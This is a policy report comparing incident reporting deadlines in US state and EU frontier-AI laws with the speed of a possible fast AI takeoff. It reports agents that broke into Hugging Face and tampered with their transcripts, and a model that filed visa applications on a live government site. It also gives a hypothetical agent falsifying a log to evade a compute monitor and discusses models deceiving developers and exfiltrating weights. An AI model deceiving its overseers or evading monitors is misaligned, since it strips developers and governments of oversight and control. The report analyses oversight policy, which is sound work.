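# Incident reporting deadlines in frontier AI laws compared with the speed of a fast AI takeoff

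## What are incident reporting deadlines and fast takeoff, and why compare them?

An incident reporting law requires a company to tell a public authority, within a set time, that something has gone wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted such laws for developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days. A fast takeoff is a scenario, so far hypothetical, in which AI systems go from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it within weeks or months. The comparison matters because a report helps a government only if it arrives in time to affect its decisions, and a fast takeoff might leave very little time.

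### What a reporting law does

Data breach notification is a familiar example. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union adopted in 2016, requires an organisation that holds personal data to notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. An organisation that takes longer must explain why. It need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

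The deadline in that rule depends on when an organisation "becomes aware" of a breach. In *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing argues that this happens once the organisation is sufficiently certain that the breach affected personal data. That can be weeks after the theft and some time after the IT department first suspected it. He also reads the 72 hours as an outer limit, so an organisation that can notify sooner must do so.

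Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have incident reporting systems too. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States to see what AI could borrow from them. They count as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. They find that such systems aim to prevent repeat accidents by learning from them and to hold the responsible company to account. Few systems do both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report incidents.

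AI adds a further reason to require incident reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that AI companies know more about their technology than governments do. Companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events, and a legal duty to report them narrows this gap in knowledge.

Learning and accountability both concern incidents that have already happened. An aviation regulator studies one near-collision to prevent another, and the lessons still apply a year later because aircraft change little in that time. Wei and Heim expressly leave out of their discussion the emergencies that an incident can escalate into. Asking whether a report would reach a government in time during a takeoff therefore means judging a tool built mostly for learning by how well it works as an alarm. A law could fail that demanding test and still do its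 ordinary job well.

### Where the time goes

The deadline in a statute covers only one part of the time between an event and a government's response. Take an invented data breach, in which an intruder copies a company's customer records on 1 March:

| Part of the delay | Begins with | Ends with | In the invented breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | the event | the company's discovery of it | 1 to 20 March (19 days) |
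| Decision that the event qualifies | the discovery | the company's conclusion that it must report | 20 to 24 March (4 days) |
| Reporting window | the start of the legal clock | the deadline for the report | 24 to 27 March (3 days) |
| Authority's reading and response | the arrival of the report | the authority's first action | 27 March to 2 April (6 days) |

The company has kept to the law, and the authority acts 32 days after the theft. If a legislature cut the reporting window from three days to one, the authority would act 30 days after the theft.

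No reporting window counts the time before a company discovers an incident, so when poor monitoring delays discovery, the deadline moves back by the same amount. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI still had to explain, among other things, how it detected the breach and how long that took. AI agents can also make detection harder. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the agents in that incident tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done.

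Deciding that an event qualifies for reporting can take longer for AI than for personal data. Whether a file contained customers' addresses is a matter of fact, while deciding whether a model deceived its developer requires interpretation. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may be unable to settle such a question without the information that the report is meant to provide. The company may also conclude that it has nothing to report. Under the GDPR, as Helbing reads it, a company that doesn't report must be able to demonstrate that there was no risk.

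How strict a reporting deadline is depends on what starts the clock. Helbing reads the GDPR as starting it at sufficient certainty, so the company investigates before the clock starts. If a law starts the clock at the first reasonable suspicion, the same number of hours is a much stricter limit because it has to cover the investigation too. Two laws with identical deadlines can therefore produce quite different delays.

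Once an authority receives a report, it has to act on it. Wei and Heim list its options: share the information with other bodies, publish it, audit the company, or take regulatory action. All of these require staff who understand the report and the legal power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will sit inside a state agency with limited authority, so that society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. They expect the US federal government to take the lead on threats to national security, so a state may have to forward a report before it reaches anyone who can use it. Some state laws restrict the forwarding of what companies disclose about their internal use of AI.

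### Takeoff and its speeds

The idea behind takeoff dates to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes explicit that this step can repeat, with each system building a successor that is better at AI research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term even when humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out, so the term alone implies nothing about speed.

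Later writers start from the classification of takeoff speeds in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its fourth chapter concerns the time between the first machine with human-level general intelligence and a radically superintelligent one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to that chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom distinguished them because they allow different responses. A reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him on the fast case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

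His argument rests on a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached the human level, partly because money and attention would pour in and later because the AI would do the work itself. He called the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement "crossover". With effort rising and recalcitrance steady or falling, he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

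The guide disputes this argument, using an example to show how weak such a loop can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a gain to cause explosive growth.

AI now does much more of the work at AI companies than in that example, where it saved each employee a few seconds. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026 and completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision. The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress, and Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are still below the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, though probably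 approaching it.

Later writers have used "fast" more loosely than Bostrom did. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. The relevant sense for reporting laws is a rise over weeks or months, which fits their usage, though Bostrom would have called a rise over several months moderate. Bostrom also measured takeoff from human-level general intelligence, while this report measures it from roughly human ability in AI research. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, since it is largely digital, has clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

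A software intelligence explosion is one way a fast takeoff could happen. Fast takeoff describes how long the rise in AI capabilities lasts, while a software intelligence explosion is a rise driven by AI systems improving AI software, without needing more computing hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *three types of intelligence explosion*, treat the software feedback loop as the classic version of the three. According to Chan and colleagues, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which in turn produces better AI systems. Software matters most in the near term because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips require manufacturing and construction that typically take years.

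An intelligence explosion that depended on hardware would be easier for outsiders to see, because it would need factories and data centres, which are hard to hide. One that ran on software could take place on computers the company already owns. Twenty-two people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. They claim only that such an explosion is possible, based on preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence.

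### Models the public has not seen

Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research, whether or not the company has released the model. Some of the gap between internal and public models exists because a company's staff can use a finished model before the company has tested and released it. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and expect the models they use internally to usually be more capable than any available to the public.

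Internal models may also run with fewer restrictions, especially in tests of the limits of their abilities. The Hugging Face break-in involved one released model and a more powerful unreleased one, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that its public products use to block high-risk cyber activity.

Arnold and Llerena think the gap may widen as developers use AI to speed up their own research. Such a company could go through several generations of models between public releases. Ord worries that if capabilities jump further with each release, society will never encounter the intermediate systems whose smaller failures it would have learned from. Incident reporting depends on these smaller failures.

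### How a reporting law can fail

If a reportable incident does happen during a takeoff, the reporting delay has to be short compared with the takeoff. Fifteen days is less than 1% of a takeoff that lasts five years, but a quarter of one that lasts sixty days. At the fast end of Bostrom's scale, legislatures can't solve this problem, because a takeoff that lasts an afternoon is over before even a 24-hour window closes. If the takeoff lasts weeks or months, though, the length of the window can make a difference, as can detection lag and how quickly the authority acts. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would then have to settle large questions much faster than its institutions normally can. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their emergency plans beforehand.

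Reporting laws can also fail because their deadlines run from a specific event, and a takeoff may not include one. For example, a company's models could go from doing a tenth of its research in spring to nearly all of it by autumn. Nobody would have stolen anything or been hurt, and every model might have done exactly what its operators asked. With no event from which to count 24 hours or 15 days, the government would learn no more under a one-hour deadline than under a one-year deadline. Chan and colleagues find that the existing mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for AI research or do not specify which indicators a company should report.

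A real takeoff might produce many incidents, as agents took on more and more of the work and overstepped their instructions. Those incidents would trigger the reporting deadlines if they were of the kind the laws describe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in.

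## What deadlines do the laws set, and who receives the reports?

The deadline and recipient for a reportable event depend on which law applies. The California, New York and Illinois laws share much of their wording. The European Union has two reporting duties with similar names and numbers, but only one applies to frontier models as such.

### California

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

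The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. The bill defines these incidents as a short list of severe events, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

The act doesn't define "discovering". A company could take it to mean the day an engineer first saw something wrong in the logs, or the day its lawyers agreed that the event met the definition of a critical safety incident. The wording slightly favours the later date, since the developer has to discover "the critical safety incident", and nobody can recognise an event as one without assessing it. Helbing reads the GDPR's "becoming aware" similarly. If a court accepted the later date, the company's investigation would not count towards the 15 days.

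If the developer finds that an incident has put people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be days after it discovers the incident. The danger must be physical, so the imminent collapse of a payment system would not shorten the deadline unless it threatened someone's life or health.

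The 24-hour disclosure does not have to go to Cal OES. The act makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, so it is somewhat unclear whether a developer that has already called the police must still report to Cal OES. A cautious company would assume that it must.

The Cal OES reporting mechanism has to cover four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
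- a short and plain description of it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A company could supply these four items quickly, which suits a first notification. But the act doesn't require it to report whether the model is still running, which safeguards failed or what it has done about the incident, all of which an official would want to know in an emergency. The act also doesn't require the date of discovery. From the four items alone, Cal OES could work out how long after the incident the report arrived, but not how much of that time passed before the company discovered the incident, so it couldn't tell whether the company had met the 15-day limit. A company that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

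A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue to collect it. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no penalty for those that don't.

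### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, so a developer based in California can fall under it.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer will almost always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a formal determination, so the belief test will usually set the deadline. Because that test depends on what the developer knew, a developer gains no time by putting off the obvious conclusion.

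Because of the word "or", a developer might claim that it complies if it reports within 72 hours of its formal determination, however long that determination took. This reading would make the reasonable-belief test redundant, and a court would probably reject it. A compliance guide in the National Law Review advises companies to assess whether the reporting trigger has been met while they are still investigating, and to record when the relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they decided to report. Those records would show how the time was spent, but the company doesn't have to include them in its report, since New York requires the same four items as California.

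The reporting period still starts only when the company learns the facts, and the statute doesn't define what it means for a company to learn something. If an automated monitor flags an event on Friday and nobody reads the alert until the following Thursday, the company could argue that it learned the facts on Thursday. This gap will matter more if AI systems take over more of the monitoring.

The 24-hour rule matches California's almost word for word. Ordinary reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to the National Law Review, the office has opened its reporting portal, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

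The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version. As in California, the penalties apply only to large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reduction as one of several changes that brought the two states' laws closer together.

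### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The reporting duty applies from that date, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor begin in 2028.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline but uses only the reasonable-belief test. This removes the ambiguity in New York's law, because the deadline does not depend on the company's own determination. Some summaries are less clear, such as that of Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, which describes the limit as 72 hours from learning of the incident. Readers could take that to mean 72 hours from confirming it.

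Illinois also requires the company to send the report simultaneously to the Attorney General, who can sue if it is late, and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency. In California and New York, the Attorney General may learn of the report only if the office that receives it passes it on.

The state's reporting mechanism must cover the same four items as California's, but the sentence on what the developer must disclose lists only the date, the reasons and the description. A company could therefore argue that a report with no mention of internal use still complies. According to Carahsoft, penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

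### The European Union's two duties

Both EU duties come from the AI Act, the general AI law the EU adopted in 2024, and both use the term "serious incident". They apply to different companies, which report to different authorities.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The company that provides the system must report to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. The report is due as soon as the company establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries. An initial report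 may be incomplete.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

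Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, and the tool unlawfully screens out applicants of one ethnic group. The firm would report to its national regulator under Article 73. If the model contributed to the harm, the model's developer would report separately to the AI Office under Article 55.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 is in a separate chapter from most of those duties, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and doesn't depend on that classification.

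"Without undue delay" is not a number. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies numbers for the companies that sign it. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter sets the period for an initial report by type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the model copying them out itself
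- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances. Article 73 has no five-day period, so a source that gives the EU deadlines as two, ten and 15 days is probably describing the rules for high-risk systems.

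The Code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because a breach or an infrastructure failure can keep spreading, so an early warning can still limit the damage. The US states instead reserve their 24-hour rule for threats of death or serious injury.

The Code also requires more detail than the state laws. An initial report has to cover the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done, and what it thinks the authorities should do. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, which adds an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days of the resolution. None of the three state laws requires a follow-up.

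Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but it has no fixed deadline, so the Commission would have to argue case by case that a delay was too long. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation under any of the state laws.

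### The deadlines side by side

| Law | Reporting window | What starts the clock | Recipient | Required contents | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is an imminent risk | "Discovering" the incident (undefined) | Cal OES; an appropriate authority under the 24-hour rule | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | $1 million per violation (large developers only) | 1 January 2026 |
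| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority under the 24-hour rule | Same four items as California | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | State emergency agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority under the 24-hour rule | Date, reasons, description; the state's reporting mechanism also covers internal use | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) | 1 January 2027 |
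| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | "Without undue delay"; for signatories 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Harm, chain of events, model, response; root cause in the final report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
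| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | Awareness of the incident | National market surveillance authority | Initial report may be incomplete | Set by member states | Duties on high-risk systems moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |

A hypothetical incident shows how much a reporting deadline depends on which event starts it. Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model, and the model's actions seriously injure someone on 1 May. The company's monitoring flags strange behaviour on 3 May. By 6 May its engineers have enough evidence to reasonably believe that the model caused the injury, and on 14 May a committee formally concludes that it did. Nobody is in further danger, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply.

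The report would be due on 9 May in Illinois and, on the most natural reading, in New York. A signatory of the EU Code would have until 21 May if it became aware of the model's involvement on 6 May. In California, the deadline under SB 53 would be 21 May if "discovering" means having good evidence, and 29 May if it means reaching a conclusion. That eight-day difference is more than twice the reporting window in New York or Illinois.

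### What an authority can do with a report

The California Legislature wanted incident reports to warn the government as well as give it a record. Its findings describe timely reporting as a way for government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's lawmakers copied most of that sentence into their own findings but left out "assess, and respond".

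New York's narrower sentence describes the powers that SB 53 gives Cal OES better than California's own sentence does. Cal OES must review every report from a developer. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The act does not let Cal OES demand more information, inspect a company, or order it to pause training or switch a model off. The Attorney General can sue a company that failed to report, but only after the deadline has passed, and the penalty would be a fine. Officials may have further powers under other laws, since SB 53 adds to existing duties without replacing them, but they would have to find those powers during an emergency.

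In New York, the office must review reports, may send them to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, both recipients must review the report, and either may pass it on. None of the three states sets a time limit for the review or for the decision to forward a report. A developer in New York could file within 72 hours, and the report could then legally wait a month for review.

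The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself if those are insufficient. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission must follow a separate procedure before using each one. Withdrawal from the market also has limited effect on a model that its developer uses only internally.

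Article 73 sets the only deadline that any of these laws imposes on an authority. A national regulator that receives a report about a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. Article 55, which covers the models most relevant to a takeoff, sets no such deadline for the AI Office.

### Who else learns of an incident

All three states exempt the incident reports they receive from public records requests. The California Legislature justified this in SB 53 by finding that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York extends the exemption to copies that its office sends to other government bodies. The AI Act also requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

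The rules on forwarding reports are also cautious. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. New York's office may choose whether to weigh those risks, and the state's law lists the severity of the incident and the need for coordination among the reasons that may favour sharing. Limits are tighter for the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must submit regularly. In California and Illinois, only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

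Other developers have no right to see a report, even if they might be about to make the same mistake. Unless the company or an official tells them, they depend on the annual summaries. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. An incident that Cal OES reviews just after one annual report would not appear until the next, almost a year later. Because so few companies train models of this size, officials may also have to remove a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous.

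There are reasons for this secrecy. Wei and Heim found that fear of punishment discourages companies from reporting, and fear of publicity probably has a similar effect. Publishing a working method for escaping a developer's controls could also help someone repeat it. The annual summaries could still help legislators revise the law, but they would come too late to warn other companies about a fault that was already spreading.

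### The White House statement of October 2026

US federal officials began to demand incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up on 4 October, responded that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relies on Axios and Anadolu Agency, reports that the task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. According to RMF24's Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force also said it would not tolerate late reports.

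"Immediately" is stricter than any of the state deadlines, but the statement specified no number of hours and no penalties, and UA.News notes that Axios described no means of checking compliance. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that on 17 October the head of the task force, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, described a reporting process that the task force still had to develop, and used the Anthropic case to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting. This implies that reporting was not yet mandatory. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which draws on media reports, the task force's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

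Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force, at its first formal meeting, assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to work out how companies should report incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies that set technical standards and work on cybersecurity published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, which gives it until 1 February 2027, counting from 4 October.

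Later talks between the companies and the government produced dates for other commitments. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, lists a promise to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a target of 31 January 2027 for the first meeting of an independent oversight committee. Auditors and committees might find problems, but these commitments set no deadline for reporting them to the government.

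Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that the task force has also urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software and is a weak source on government policy, so the claim needs confirmation. The policy would address the problem that Wei and Heim identified, but it would also weaken the accountability that reporting laws are meant to provide.

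A future federal process could change how the state laws work, because all three allow a federal standard to replace their own reporting rules. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard, and breaks state law if it doesn't. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against any company that chose to follow it.

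Substituting a federal standard for state reporting rules could also leave states uninformed. California doesn't require the federal standard to include a report to the state, so Cal OES might never see an incident that a company had reported to federal officials. New York requires the company to send its office a copy at the same time. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits equivalent to the state's own. A California report sent directly to federal officials would not have to wait for the state to forward it, but the federal standard could set a deadline as long as 15 days and still qualify under California's law.

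## Which events must be reported, and which need not be?

The reporting deadlines apply only to events that meet a legal definition. The three US state laws cover four kinds of extreme event. The EU covers a wider range of harm, down to the death of one person, and companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to report a somewhat longer list of events. None of these laws counts a rise in a model's abilities as an incident.

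### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
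- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The New York and Illinois texts use the same list, almost word for word. New York's legislature first passed a different bill, in which incidents could include breaches by outsiders and alarming behaviour by the models themselves, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53. The compromise kept some of New York's provisions but took much of its wording from SB 53.

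California's SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Under the clause on weights, a developer whose best model was stolen would not have to tell Cal OES unless somebody was hurt. If the thief used the model six months later to attack a hospital and a patient died, the theft would become reportable. But the developer would first have to connect the death to the stolen copy, which it could not monitor on someone else's computers.

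SB 53's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly, so that a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. This definition only helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not widen the developer's duty to report.

The loss-of-control clause applies only if someone is physically hurt, though even a minor injury is enough. A model could run for weeks on computers that its developer can't reach without meeting that condition. The act also doesn't define "loss of control", which could mean that nobody can shut the model down, or merely that the model did something its operators had forbidden.

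### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four clauses depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

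The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois enacted a virtually identical definition.

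The definition includes "development" and "use", so it covers models that a company runs only internally. It excludes lawful activities of the federal government and information from a model that was already publicly accessible in much the same form. It also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

The thresholds are high. If an unsupervised model stole $900 million from a bank's customers, the loss would fall short of the $1 billion threshold. If it stole $600 million from each of two banks, the total would exceed $1 billion, but the company could argue that these were two incidents. A fall in share prices never counts, because the act excludes losses in the value of equity. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries can be added together, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 35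 would pass the casualty threshold.

The law is less clear on whether the harm itself has to reach these numbers before a company must report it. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people, and it kills 12. An official could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised and that the 12 deaths resulted from it. The company could reply that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties. The company's reading seems closer to the text, though the law's purpose supports the official's.

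Three of the four clauses therefore apply only after somebody has suffered harm. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois relaxes this requirement slightly when the cause of a death is uncertain, but not when nobody has died, because the developer must still reasonably believe that one of the four events has happened.

### Deception of the developer

The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, so it is the states' best chance of an early warning. A developer has to report an event under this clause only if it meets every part. In a hypothetical case, a company leaves an AI agent to run experiments on its computers overnight. A monitor stops any job that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The agent edits the usage log so its job looks smaller, and the job runs until morning.

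The agent must have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer. The act doesn't define this term, but falsifying a log is deceptive in any ordinary sense. If the agent had switched the monitor off and left a record of doing so, the company could argue that there was no deception. It is harder to classify an omission, such as the agent exceeding the limit and leaving that out of its summary the next day. A model that lied to a customer would not meet this part of the clause, because the deception must be aimed at the developer.

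The deception must serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The edited log does this because it defeats the limit on computing power. An agent that reported a failed experiment as a success would also be deceiving its developer, but probably to appear competent rather than to get around a control. Telling these cases apart requires a judgement about the model's purpose. Engineers might look for evidence of that purpose in the model's written reasoning, and they could reasonably disagree about what they found.

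The behaviour must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Overnight research work is not an evaluation, so the invented case qualifies. If the company had planted the monitor to see whether the agent would tamper with it, the same act would be exempt. The exemption makes sense because otherwise every test that found deception could create a legal duty to report, which would give companies a reason to test less. But it also means that companies need not report what they find in tests designed to detect deception, which is where they are most likely to find it.

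The exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a company tests a model's hacking skills and the model unexpectedly falsifies its logs, the exemption probably doesn't apply. The company might argue that it designed the test to elicit whatever the model would do under pressure, including deception.

Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest condition to satisfy. One engineer could argue that an agent willing to falsify logs is more likely to evade its developer's control in a more dangerous setting. Another could answer that a longer experiment does not make an incident with more than 50 casualties any more likely. Both positions are defensible, and the act provides no method for choosing between them.

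The act also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is the company's latest risk assessment, and that assessment already notes that the model sometimes falsifies logs, another instance may not show an increase. A company that documented bad behaviour thoroughly could then have fewer incidents to report. Similarly, each generation of models during a takeoff might deceive its developer slightly more skilfully than the last, without any single event showing a material increase in risk.

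The company makes all these judgements first, using evidence that only it holds. Arnold and Llerena's objection that a company may lack the information to settle such questions is strongest here.

### The EU's serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that causes, directly or indirectly, at least one of these harms:

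- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the definition, which has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The model also doesn't need to have evaded control, attacked anyone or helped to build a weapon.

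The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the Commission's proposed reading of these terms. It covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the separate duty on general-purpose models. But both duties use the same definition, so the draft is a useful indication of what the terms mean.

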